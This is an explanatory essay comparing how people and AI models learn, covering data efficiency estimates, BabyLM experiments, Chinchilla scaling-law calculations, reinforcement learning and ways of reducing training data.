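# Whether AI can learn as people do: data efficiency, missing cognitive skills, and human oversight at machine speed

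## What learning means for a person and for an AI model

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Engineers make one by training a neural network, a very large set of simple numerical units joined by adjustable connections, on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. The trained model can process a long report in seconds and answer questions about it. People who doubt that such systems learn in the human sense usually accept all this, but they argue that a system can process data quickly without learning as people do.

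Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models learn "essentially nothing" after release. Human experts collect the data, choose the order of training, and build a new model when the old one no longer fits the world, all of which a child does alone.

The general claim includes several narrower ones about weaknesses that speed does not make up for. Models need far more data than people to reach the same skill (they have low data efficiency). They stop learning once people start using them. They cope badly with tasks unlike anything in their training, and they do not decide for themselves what to find out next.

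Each of these can be true while another is false. A network trained on trillions of words has poor data efficiency by any ordinary measure, yet it will often pick up a new notation from one example, as the LessWrong essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* adds a distinction between what a model can do and how it came to do it. It says that language models do not develop their abilities as people do, even if the abilities are alike.

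### How a model comes to know things

A neural network starts with random weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters facts or grammar directly. The network picks up information about Paris or the past tense because it helps with prediction.

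The closest human counterpart to pretraining is how infants learn by looking and listening. Newborns can tell apart speech sounds from many languages. Between six and twelve months, without lessons, they get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing the rest. Dupoux and colleagues class both this and pretraining as learning from observation, but the two differ in who selects the data. Infants turn towards faces and voices and pay most attention to moderately complex scenes, while a network gets text that engineers selected and has no built-in way to request other data.

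Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check the answer, so scoring takes little effort. If no attempt succeeds, through luck or prior knowledge, there is nothing to reinforce. In the 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that a student might work a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method generates hundreds to thousands of attempts at each one.

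Toddlers learn to walk by trial and error too. They roll, crawl, stand and wobble, and at first make little attempt to copy how adults move around. But a toddler with a new toy may poke at it, watch another child use it and listen to a parent's advice in one afternoon. A language model's training separates these ways of learning into stages, in an order that people set beforehand.

Then the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. After that, training and use are separate, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains. A company may collect feedback, train a new version, test it and swap it in, but telling the model that it did well doesn't change its weights. One good reason for the freeze is that users could easily talk a model into racism if every piece of feedback altered it, as *Teaching AI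 to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, observes. People have no real equivalent of the freeze, since a healthy adult cannot help learning from a day's work.

A model whose weights are frozen can still adapt to examples in its current input, which is called in-context learning. Given the pairs strawberry and red, banana and yellow, and then the word plum, it will usually supply the right colour. The examples change the numbers that flow through the network but not its weights. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) compares in-context learning to working memory, the store in which people hold what they are thinking about, and the slow adjustment of weights to practice. A violinist, for example, may need 10,000 hours to master the instrument, yet can quickly work out how the strings of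 an unfamiliar mandolin are tuned.

They tested the comparison with a sorting task. A small network saw 32 labelled items that differed in two features, similar to the length and slant of a line, and had to sort new items into two categories. In the simple version one feature determined the category, while in the harder version it depended on both features together, which makes the rule hard to put into words. People learn the simple version better when the examples of each category come in a block, and the harder version better when the examples are shuffled. The network showed both patterns. It solved the simple version in context and fell back on slow changes to its weights for the harder one.

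Part of that match came from how the researchers had prepared the network. They had trained it on simple rules with examples in blocks, which gave it a preference for blocks. Ready-made language models without this training also did better with blocks on a related task.

In-context learning differs from human working memory in both capacity and retention. A person can hold only a handful of items in mind, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model long since superseded, could take in about 2 million tokens, or some 25 novels. But a violinist who works out how to play the mandolin today will probably still know it tomorrow, whereas a model loses what it picks up in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless something outside the weights stores it.

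The harness handles that storage. It is the software around a model that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. A harness can save notes to a file or database and put them back into the input next time, which is how Anthropic's Claude seems to remember a returning user. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats such notes as functionally the same as the summaries a model writes when its input grows too long, since both are compressed messages to a later copy of the model.

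Transformer compares an AI model that relies on written notes to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on clues tattooed on his body. A diary is a more obvious comparison, but a diarist also remembers the day. Notes are also a poor substitute for practice when learning a skill such as parking a car.

Continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping what was learned before. Sources disagree about whether a model that only saves notes has learned. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, from the newsletter Gradient Flow, counts any lasting improvement a system gains from its own use, whether it is stored in a memory, in instructions the system has revised or in the weights. The publication Transformer counts only changes to the weights as learning. Under that stricter definition, a Lawfare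 analysis from early 2026 found that researchers had not yet made continual learning robust enough to build into the leading models. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills when training changes its weights to fit something new.

Research has since produced at least one partial exception. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a team led by Jiajun Fan gave a model its own weights and its graded answers, and let it edit the weights directly. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that the model, which has 27 billion weights, became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 previously unseen mathematics problems by weakening an internal pattern that distinguished its finished answers from those that ran out of tokens. This fixed a fault in how the model used its existing knowledge, which is much less than learning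 a new trade on the job.

### Five things a learner can use up

Comparisons between people and machines often go wrong because "how much it took to learn" can refer to five different quantities. Data seen is the material that reached the learner, such as words, images or board positions. Interactions with the world are actions the learner takes that produce a response from something outside it. Computation is the number of calculations performed, or the brain's equivalent. Elapsed time is clock time, and energy is what the body or hardware uses.

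A person can become a passable player of an unfamiliar board game by reading the rules and playing twenty half-hour games against a friend. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses roughly 0.2 kilowatt-hours over those ten hours, about as much as an electric kettle uses in four minutes. A program can instead learn by playing against itself. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind system that learned chess and Go this way, trained on about 40 million games. That is some 180 times the 219,000 games a person would play at ten a day for sixty years.

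A person, then, learns from far fewer games than the program does. The program can still learn in less time, since thousands of chips can play at once without rest. It may also need fewer interactions with the world, because it needs no outside opponent. However, it uses more computation and energy.

People can disagree about whether games a program plays against itself count as experience or as thinking. In the discussion under *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, one commenter imagines a finding that AlphaZero needed only 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules and played the other 39,999,900 "in its head". The commenter would still count all the games when comparing AlphaZero with people. A person who replays a game mentally takes in little new information while doing so, so rehearsal uses up part of a limited life. Such rehearsal is still useful to an engineer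 who has plenty of chips but little data.

EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, deliberately uses more computation so that it can learn from fewer interactions with a game. Across a standard set of Atari video games, its average score passed the human benchmark after about two hours of play per game, although it still did badly on some games where rewards are rare. It planned its moves using a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including after a given action. It also reused records of earlier play to learn more from them.

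A test that counts only one of the five can therefore make an inefficient learner look efficient. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's set of unfamiliar games for AI systems, counts moves but not any reasoning between them. Its designers call this choice "opinionated".

### Efficiency or final skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, made the best-known case for putting data efficiency first. He distinguished skill from intelligence, the process that produces it. His definition of intelligence, which his organisation ARC Prize still uses, rates a system by how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks. The rating takes account of the system's priors (what it already knows or assumes before it meets a task) and its experience of the task. In outline, the measure divides the difficulty of generalising beyond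 that experience by the sum of priors and experience.

Experience is in the denominator because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" any level of performance, in ARC Prize's word. In the extreme case, a program could store a good reply to every position in the board game and play superbly without having worked anything out. Under Chollet's measure, two players of equal strength can score very differently if one needed twenty games and the other 40 million. Priors are in the denominator for a similar reason. The person who needed twenty games had probably played dozens of other board games first, and a fair comparison has to count those too.

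*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that such a broad concept reduces to it.

A more practical objection is that only the final skill matters. Under what ARC Prize calls the consensus definition, artificial general intelligence is a system that can automate most economically valuable work, regardless of how it acquired the ability. Patel doubts that models have become much more data-efficient in recent years, but explains in *The data black hole at the center of AI* why training them can still make economic sense. It would never be worth training a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site, before becoming a competent programmer, but an AI developer can train a model that way and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

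The argument is strong for work that many people do in much the same way, because developers can train a model for it in advance. It is weaker for jobs that regularly involve unforeseen problems, because learning quickly is part of the skill. Patel counts software engineering among these jobs.

Speed lets an AI system do more work per hour with the same skill, but someone still has to answer for that work, so the final skill is not all that matters. Two arrangements for oversight are common. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the system's output or action before it takes effect, as when a programmer accepts or rejects each code change. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If a system finishes in minutes what takes a day to check, it will soon have more work waiting than its reviewer can read, and the reviewer must either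 delay the work or let some of it through unread.

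## How much data people and models learn from

Data seen is the easiest to measure of the five quantities a learner can use up, at least for language, because anyone can count words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, a person has been awake for about 105,000 hours by age 18 and has taken in about 210 million words. Developers train the leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

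A training set of 10 trillion tokens is about 48,000 times Patel's figure of 210 million for a person. If the training set holds 200 trillion tokens, the ratio rises to about 950,000, close to the million that Patel mentions. The estimates differ twentyfold because the companies behind the leading models seldom publish the size of their training sets. Developers of open models tend to disclose more. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model, on about 40 trillion tokens, or 190,000 times Patel's figure for a person. Patel treats a word as one token. At three quarters of a word per token, the person's total becomes 280 million tokens and every ratio falls by a quarter, which hardly matters with numbers this large.

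Estimates of how many words a person takes in are also uncertain. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank (2023) worked out upper and lower bounds from recordings of what children hear. A child in talkative surroundings hears about a million words a month, almost exactly Patel's rate. A child who hears little speech may get only 100,000. A 20-year-old who has also read two or three books a week for much of their life may have reached 400 million words. The table compares some of these people with two sizes of training set, again counting a word as a token.

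| Learner | Words so far | Ratio to 10 trillion tokens | Ratio to 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 1.7 million | 17 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot of speech | 60 million | 170,000 | 1.7 million |
| 18-year-old at 2,000 words an hour | 210 million | 48,000 | 480,000 |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 25,000 | 250,000 |

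In 2023, Frank put the gap at four or five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. He used GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind trained on about a trillion. His figure is lower than most in the table because training sets have since grown at least tenfold, while the amount of language children hear has stayed about the same.

Frank points out that a child who hears a tenth as much speech as others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. So people do not seem to need hundreds of millions of words to be able to reason about an unfamiliar task.

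The ratios are an imperfect measure of data efficiency because people and models don't learn the same skills. A large training set includes computer code, dozens of languages and most of the subjects taught at a university. No five-year-old has learned all that, so we can't tell from the table how much text a model needs to learn English alone.

### The 92,000-year claim

Many people have seen a more vivid version of this comparison, in which a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. The claim appears in a June 2025 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *Brains over Bots* (2025). LuCiD, a British research centre whose members took part in the same work, repeated it in *New Research Shows Why Toddlers Still Beat AI at Learning Language*. Neither gives a calculation or a source for the number. Both announce a theoretical paper on how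 children build up a language, *Constructing language* by Rowland, Westermann and colleagues (2026), but its abstract does not include the number. According to a note at the foot of the press release, the institute used the language models Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 in creating the text, though there is no evidence that the number came from them.

The figure of 92,000 years most likely comes from dividing a training set of about a trillion words by the speed at which people take in language. At 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in 11.7 million words a year, or just over a trillion in 92,000 years. The same division gives about 860,000 years for a training set of 10 trillion tokens. A child who hears only 100,000 words a month would need more than 800,000 years to hear a trillion words.

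The number therefore describes how long a person would have to listen, and it depends heavily on which model and which child are compared. It doesn't measure how long ChatGPT took to train, because thousands of chips working at once get through a training set in a small fraction of a human lifetime. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) calculates a daily rate instead, which is harder to misread. To get through a trillion words by the age of 13, a child would have to hear some 200 million a day, or more than 2,000 every second without sleep.

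The claim also doesn't show how much of that trillion ChatGPT needed to learn language, because its developers had no reason to stop training it once it could form a correct sentence.

### Counting the senses

A child who hears the word "dog" is often looking at one and may be touching it. Counting words leaves out this sensory input. In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, tried to account for it using the optic nerve, which connects each eye to the brain.

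The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, which comes to about 1,150 terabytes. A language model's training set of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes. By this count, the four-year-old has received 57 times as much data as the model, and by age 12 the child will have received about 170 times as much.

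The LessWrong essay on the deep learning gap, published in 2026, revises nearly every term in LeCun's estimate. The biggest change is to the data rate of each fibre. In 2006 Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas and used them to estimate that a human retina transmits about 10 million bits per second. Spread over a million fibres, that is 10 bits per second each, an eighth of LeCun's 10 bytes. Because the two eyes see largely the same scene, the essay also counts the second eye as adding a fifth to the total instead of doubling it.

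That leaves 12 million bits a second. A child is awake for roughly 200 million seconds before turning 12, and so receives 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes. For the model, the essay uses a larger and more recent training set of 40 trillion tokens. It counts each token as about 4 bits, less than its size on disk, because much of any text is predictable from what came before. The total is 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child receives 15 times as much data. If tokens count at their full storage size of 16 bits, the child receives only about 4 times as much.

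Even 15 probably overstates the child's lead. The calculation removes the predictable part of the text but much less of the predictable part of vision, and a child sees the same kitchen, the same faces and the same walk to school over and over. If this slow repetition makes up fourteen fifteenths of what the eyes send, the child has no lead. The comparison also leaves out the pictures and video that developers use to train many current models.

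Patel, by contrast, estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would be a hundred to several thousand times less data than a leading model gets. The two results conflict mainly because there is no agreed way to convert a second of seeing into tokens. The child gets more data than the model if we count bits from the retina, but far less if we count the kind of tokens a model might use for images.

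If people learned quickly because they take in so much visual data, people born blind should be slow learners in general, and they aren't. This argument doesn't depend on which units are used to measure data. Patel makes it, and a commenter under the LessWrong essay extends it to deafblind people. They may lack knowledge that depends directly on the missing sense, such as what a colour looks like, but they reach ordinary general intelligence.

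The strength of the reply depends on how much data the other senses contribute. The commenter believes that vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, though he grants that the counting method is controversial. If that is right, a blind child gets less than a hundredth of the data a sighted child gets, and less than the language model does on the essay's figures. The essay's own guess, however, is that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own body might together double the visual total, in which case a blind child would still receive about as much data as the eyes would have supplied. The reply is therefore good evidence that people do not need vision in particular, but weaker evidence that sensory experience as a whole doesn't matter, since deafblind people still handle objects, move about and get a response when they act.

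Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are no less intelligent. He offers no measurement, and it isn't obvious why someone who signs with family and friends all day would take in so much less language than someone who talks with them.

### Models trained on a child's ration

A more direct test is to give a model about as many words as a child gets and see what it learns. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in a competition called BabyLM. The main track limits training text to 100 million words, roughly what a child has met by the age of 13, and a smaller track limits it to 10 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. The organisers supply text from speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, recorded conversations and the simplified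 English edition of Wikipedia, but entrants can use their own.

A training text can match the number of words a child hears without resembling the child's surroundings. Researchers found that the official text contained proportionally more toxic and hateful sentences than the data behind BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The organisers have since cleaned the text.

Since 2025 the organisers have also limited training to about ten passes through the text. In the 2024 contest, models that made many more passes did better, which favoured teams with more computers. The repetition also made the models less like children, who do not hear every sentence hundreds of times. The organisers set no other limit on computation, partly because they doubt that any entry uses more of it than a child's brain does.

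Much of the testing concerns grammar. The best-known test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75% as the best English score on the competition's leaderboard in early May 2026, while entries were still open. It also presents a model trained from scratch on French under the 100-million-word limit, which scored 85.97% on a comparable test of Quebec French. These models have learned a good deal of grammar from roughly as many words as a child encounters, although the best English one still got almost one pair in five wrong.

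Most of the successful entries changed what the model has to predict during training. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, came first with both word budgets. It trained on two tasks at once: predicting the next word, as chatbots do, and filling in blanks anywhere in a sentence, as BERT does. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner on standard language tasks with 10 million words was a fill-in-the-blank model that adapted its choice of blanks as training went on. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that BERT-like models, which read a sentence in both directions, also won all three tracks of a Chinese-language contest with 18 teams. GPT-BERT was still the organisers' baseline for the English tracks in 2026.

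Methods borrowed from childhood have fared worse. In curriculum learning, the model starts with short, simple sentences and moves on to harder ones, as in a school reading scheme. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that this was again the most common approach and again not among the most effective. The Transmitter describes one exception from 2024, in which Suchir Salhan of the University of Cambridge and colleagues ordered the types of missing words the model had to fill in, rather than the sentences. The model began with nouns and verbs, then moved on to other parts of speech such as conjunctions and adjectives, in a sequence based on theories of how children acquire language. This helped in several languages.

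Pictures haven't helped so far. No entry in the competition's image track beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry in a later track, where a larger model gave feedback, beat the best of those trained on text alone. Choshen and colleagues have merged both tracks into the main ones. The image results are weak evidence against the importance of the senses, because a captioned photograph of a dog is a poor substitute for living with one.

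The models fall short most clearly at in-context learning, which means learning from the current input. Frank's schoolchild with the board game can do this kind of thing after a few million words. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the 2025 models by giving them instructions or a few examples, but concluded that in-context learning does not emerge robustly from so little data. They cite earlier work which found that the internal mechanisms for it develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, some 20 to 40 times the larger word budget. The organisers still listed this as an open problem in 2026.

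Frank told MIT Technology Review in August 2026 that toddlers produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, whereas training GPT-2 on 30 million yields "a nonsense generator" (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). GPT-2 is an OpenAI design from 2019, and BabyLM's organisers use it only as a naive baseline, so his example doesn't show the best that anyone can do with 30 million words. But better scores on tests that compare pairs of sentences do not contradict him, because a model can score "the keys are" above "the keys is" and still be unable to write sensibly about keys.

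### Through one child's eyes

BabyLM's text comes from thousands of speakers and writers. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University instead used recordings of one child's experience. A boy known as Sam had worn a head-mounted camera now and then between the ages of six and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, around 1% of his waking hours in that period, as still frames with a transcript of nearby speech. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* describes what they did with this data.

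One network processed the frames and another the words, and training mapped both into a shared mathematical space, where a picture of a ball could be matched with the word "ball". Nobody had cleaned up the recordings, in which people often talked about things that weren't in view, or talked to each other. The researchers then showed the model four frames from Sam's recordings and asked which one contained a particular object, such as a ball. It chose correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also recognised many of the objects in pictures from other sources.

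Jessica Sullivan, a psychologist who helped produce the recordings but not the study, had believed that learning a word's meaning required specific machinery built into the mind, but the result changed her view. It shows that a fairly generic network can connect some nouns with objects using a tiny part of one child's experience, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every such connection needs enormous amounts of data.

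It covers only a small part of learning a language, though. The model learned tens of words, all names for visible things. It did well on "sand" and "car" but no better than chance on "hand" and "room", and Lake noted that this doesn't match the order in which children learn words. The model also received its words already separated in a transcript, while Sam had to pick them out of a stream of sound.

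More footage has not solved the problem. In a newer test, the EgoBabyVLM Challenge, models must learn from the pictures and speech in about a thousand hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of babies and toddlers. Current leading designs do very badly. The test's developers, from Meta, Stanford and other institutions, suggest that models may need to track events over longer periods and pick up on social cues such as where a parent is looking.

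### From the gap to its cause

Models learn from far more text than people do on any reasonable set of assumptions. Frank allows that part of the apparent difference between children and models may come from testing them differently, since researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard ones. But fairer tests would not remove the gap, because adults pass most of the tests that researchers set for language models after encountering a tiny fraction of the language that models do.

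Frank lists three possible explanations for why people need so much less data: what evolution has built into the brain, the richness of the senses, and how much of a child's language comes from conversations the child takes part in. He doesn't treat these as competing explanations, and word counts are consistent with any combination of them. They are also consistent with the brain using a learning method that gets more out of each sentence.

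## Why training takes so much data, and how far that can be reduced

Large language models learn more from each token than small ones. If that continued without limit, a big enough model would need no more text than a person, and size would explain the gap in data efficiency. Researchers can estimate how much larger models reduce the need for data by using a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data.

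### The Chinchilla scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) published the most widely used one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the experiments. α and β determine how quickly the two terms shrink as N and D grow. With their estimate of 0.2849 for β,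 doubling the amount of text reduces the data term by about 18%.

Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token of training text, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between more weights and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in about equal proportion as the budget increases. They tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. It outperformed Gopher, which has four times as many weights and took about the same amount of computation to train.

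### What infinite size would save

The formula also gives the amount of data that a developer could save by making a model as large as possible. The calculation starts from a model that splits its budget in the best way. With the budget fixed, adding 1% more weights means using about 1% less text. This lowers the size term by about α per cent and raises the data term by about β per cent. At the best split the two changes cancel out, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives with calculus:

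α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. If the number of weights now grows without limit, the size term disappears. The data term can then rise to the old total without making the model any worse. Let D′ be the smaller amount of text that is now enough:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the constants from 2022, an infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that those constants were slightly wrong because the original fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, the model would need about 7.1 times less text.

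Newer experiments give broadly similar results. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the formula to models with up to 600 million weights. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, Meta, 2026) compared the formula with a version that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power, so that the benefit of more text depends on the size of the model. This change does not affect the equation for the saving, because two models with equal sums still have equal losses. The table shows the saving for each set of constants.

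| Source of the constants | α | β | Saving from infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |
| Videau and colleagues, original formula, 302 earlier runs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Videau and colleagues, new formula, same runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
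| Videau and colleagues, original formula, their own runs | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, new formula, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that making models larger reduces the data they need by a factor of about ten. He thinks people are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than models, so he concludes that size cannot explain the difference and that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

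His figure applies only to models that start from the best split. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the best split calls for, because a small model costs less to run. On the corrected constants, an infinitely large model could match a model with 10 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens using about 100 billion tokens, a hundredth as many. That is still nearly 500 times what a person has taken in by age 18, so Patel's conclusion stands if the formula holds.

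### The brain as a very large learner

Patel also considers the reply that the brain needs no special learning method because it is much larger, for the amount of data it gets, than any model an engineer would pay to train. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and some estimates are higher. Patel assumes that the leading models have around 5 trillion weights, though their developers seldom publish the number. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a weight, the brain is 20 times larger. It also gets very little data, because childhood is short. Evolution could add synapses if people ate more, but it couldn't add a trillion words to a childhood.

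The Chinchilla formula doesn't support this. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model that read 210 million tokens once would only match a model trained on about 1.5 billion tokens with the best split of computing power between size and data. That second model would have fewer than 60 million weights. Language models that small struggle to write a coherent page, which most 18-year-olds can do. Either the brain learns by a better method, or the formula fails for a learner with so many connections and so little data.

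It could well fail, because nobody has tested it anywhere near that point. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the losses were unexpectedly high. Those runs had the least text for their size, fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight. A brain with 100 trillion synapses and 210 million words has one word for every 480,000 synapses, a ratio about 190,000 times smaller.

Even within the range that researchers can test, Videau and colleagues found that the original formula makes its largest errors where model size and data are most out of balance. Its predictions of the loss for their three largest runs were off by 5.2% on average, compared with 0.7% for their own version. An error of 5% matters because Chinchilla's entire data term is less than 4% of its loss on the corrected constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports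 that the formula's predictions get worse as the compute used for the predicted runs moves further from that of the runs used to fit it.

These problems make "seven times" a poor guide to what a brain-sized model could do, but they don't show that such a model would learn as efficiently as a person. The five discarded runs did worse than expected. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, standard models trained on 10 to 100 million words improved as they grew, then got worse, although under the formula extra weights never do harm.

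The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes grants that the large-brain explanation is coherent but rejects it. He points out that brains learn continually and plan with a model of the world, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. Nobody knows how many weights a synapse is equivalent to, either. Patel's calculation is good evidence that developers won't reach human data efficiency just by enlarging today's models, but much weaker evidence about how the brain achieves it.

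### Why reinforcement learning takes so many attempts

The scaling law covers pretraining, where every token gives the model some feedback. At the earlier estimate of about 4 bits of information per token of text, a model can learn up to 40,000 bits from 10,000 tokens. In reinforcement learning, the same model might write a 10,000-token solution to a mathematics problem and find out only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, an average attempt provides only about 0.01 bits, because failure was the expected result. Unlike a teacher's comment, the score doesn't show which step went wrong.

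This is why training takes the hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem mentioned earlier. The training method, GRPO, judges each attempt against others at the same problem. The model writes the attempts itself, so they mostly use computation. Patel describes the process as producing synthetic data: the developer uses computation to find good solutions, then trains the model on them.

Reinforcement learning also needs material from people to get the model to its first successes. According to Patel, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. He cites job listings from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply such data. The listings include jobs for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings. They show how specialised the material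 is, but not how much of it a model needs to learn a skill.

Patel uses this to answer people who compare pretraining to evolution. Even if trillions of tokens only give a model what a person inherits, the pretrained model still needs a large supply of examples and exercises to learn a new programming language, whereas an educated person can learn one without a hundred professors.

### Asking people more useful questions

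Developers can reduce human input by choosing more carefully what to ask. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Their choices train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as scores for training the language model. Developers usually collect all the choices first, using answers from the untrained version, and many of these comparisons provide little information.

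Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried a more selective approach in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. For each request, a language model with 9 billion weights wrote 16 answers. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model then estimated which answer a person would prefer in each pair. The system selected the pair on which their estimates varied most and collected a preference between the two answers. When the request was to classify the sentiment of a comment, for instance, it would select "positive" and "Neutral." rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

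The system updated both the reward model and the language model after each batch of 64 requests, so that later questions were about the improved model's answers. Earlier attempts at this kind of continuous training had often collapsed after a while. The team prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched what the usual approach achieved with 200,000. Extending the two curves, the team expects a million choices to match the results of a billion under the usual approach, a thousandfold reduction. This estimate extrapolates a formula well beyond the data, since the experiment had only 200,000 training requests.

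The tenfold saving was measured with simulated human choices. Another reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, made the choices and also judged the final answers. Real raters disagree and change their minds, so the saving may be smaller with them. The method also uses more computation on each question, since the model has to write 16 answers to find two worth comparing.

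### Getting more out of the same text

Developers can also use more computation to make up for having less data in pretraining. They had little reason to do this while they could easily find more text. The simplest way is to train on the same text more than once.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much models gain from training on the same text repeatedly. They trained one model with 8.7 billion weights on 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size on four passes through 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. Further repetition helped less and less, and the benefit faded quickly after about 16 passes. According to the formula they fitted to their results, repeating a text, however many times, is worth no more than training on about 16 times as much new text.

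They also looked for the best use of 100 million tokens, roughly the number of words a 13-year-old has encountered. Using larger models and more passes over the data cut the loss by more than half compared with the usual split between model size and data, but the best results took around 7,000 times as much computation.

"Repeat the data four times" has since become a common rule of thumb, but Qin and colleagues found in July 2026 that repetition helps less for large models and for models that already have plenty of text for their size. They estimate that the rule is right only for models with around 3 billion weights and about 20 new tokens per weight. This estimate is an extrapolation, since their largest model had 600 million weights. It is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which the repeated text contained only 5 new tokens per weight.

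Paraphrasing gave similar results. Qin and colleagues had a small language model rewrite documents as questions, tables and other formats. This worked better than repeating the original documents when small models had little text to train on. They expect rewriting to stop helping once a model has at least 7 billion weights or at least four times the usual amount of training text.

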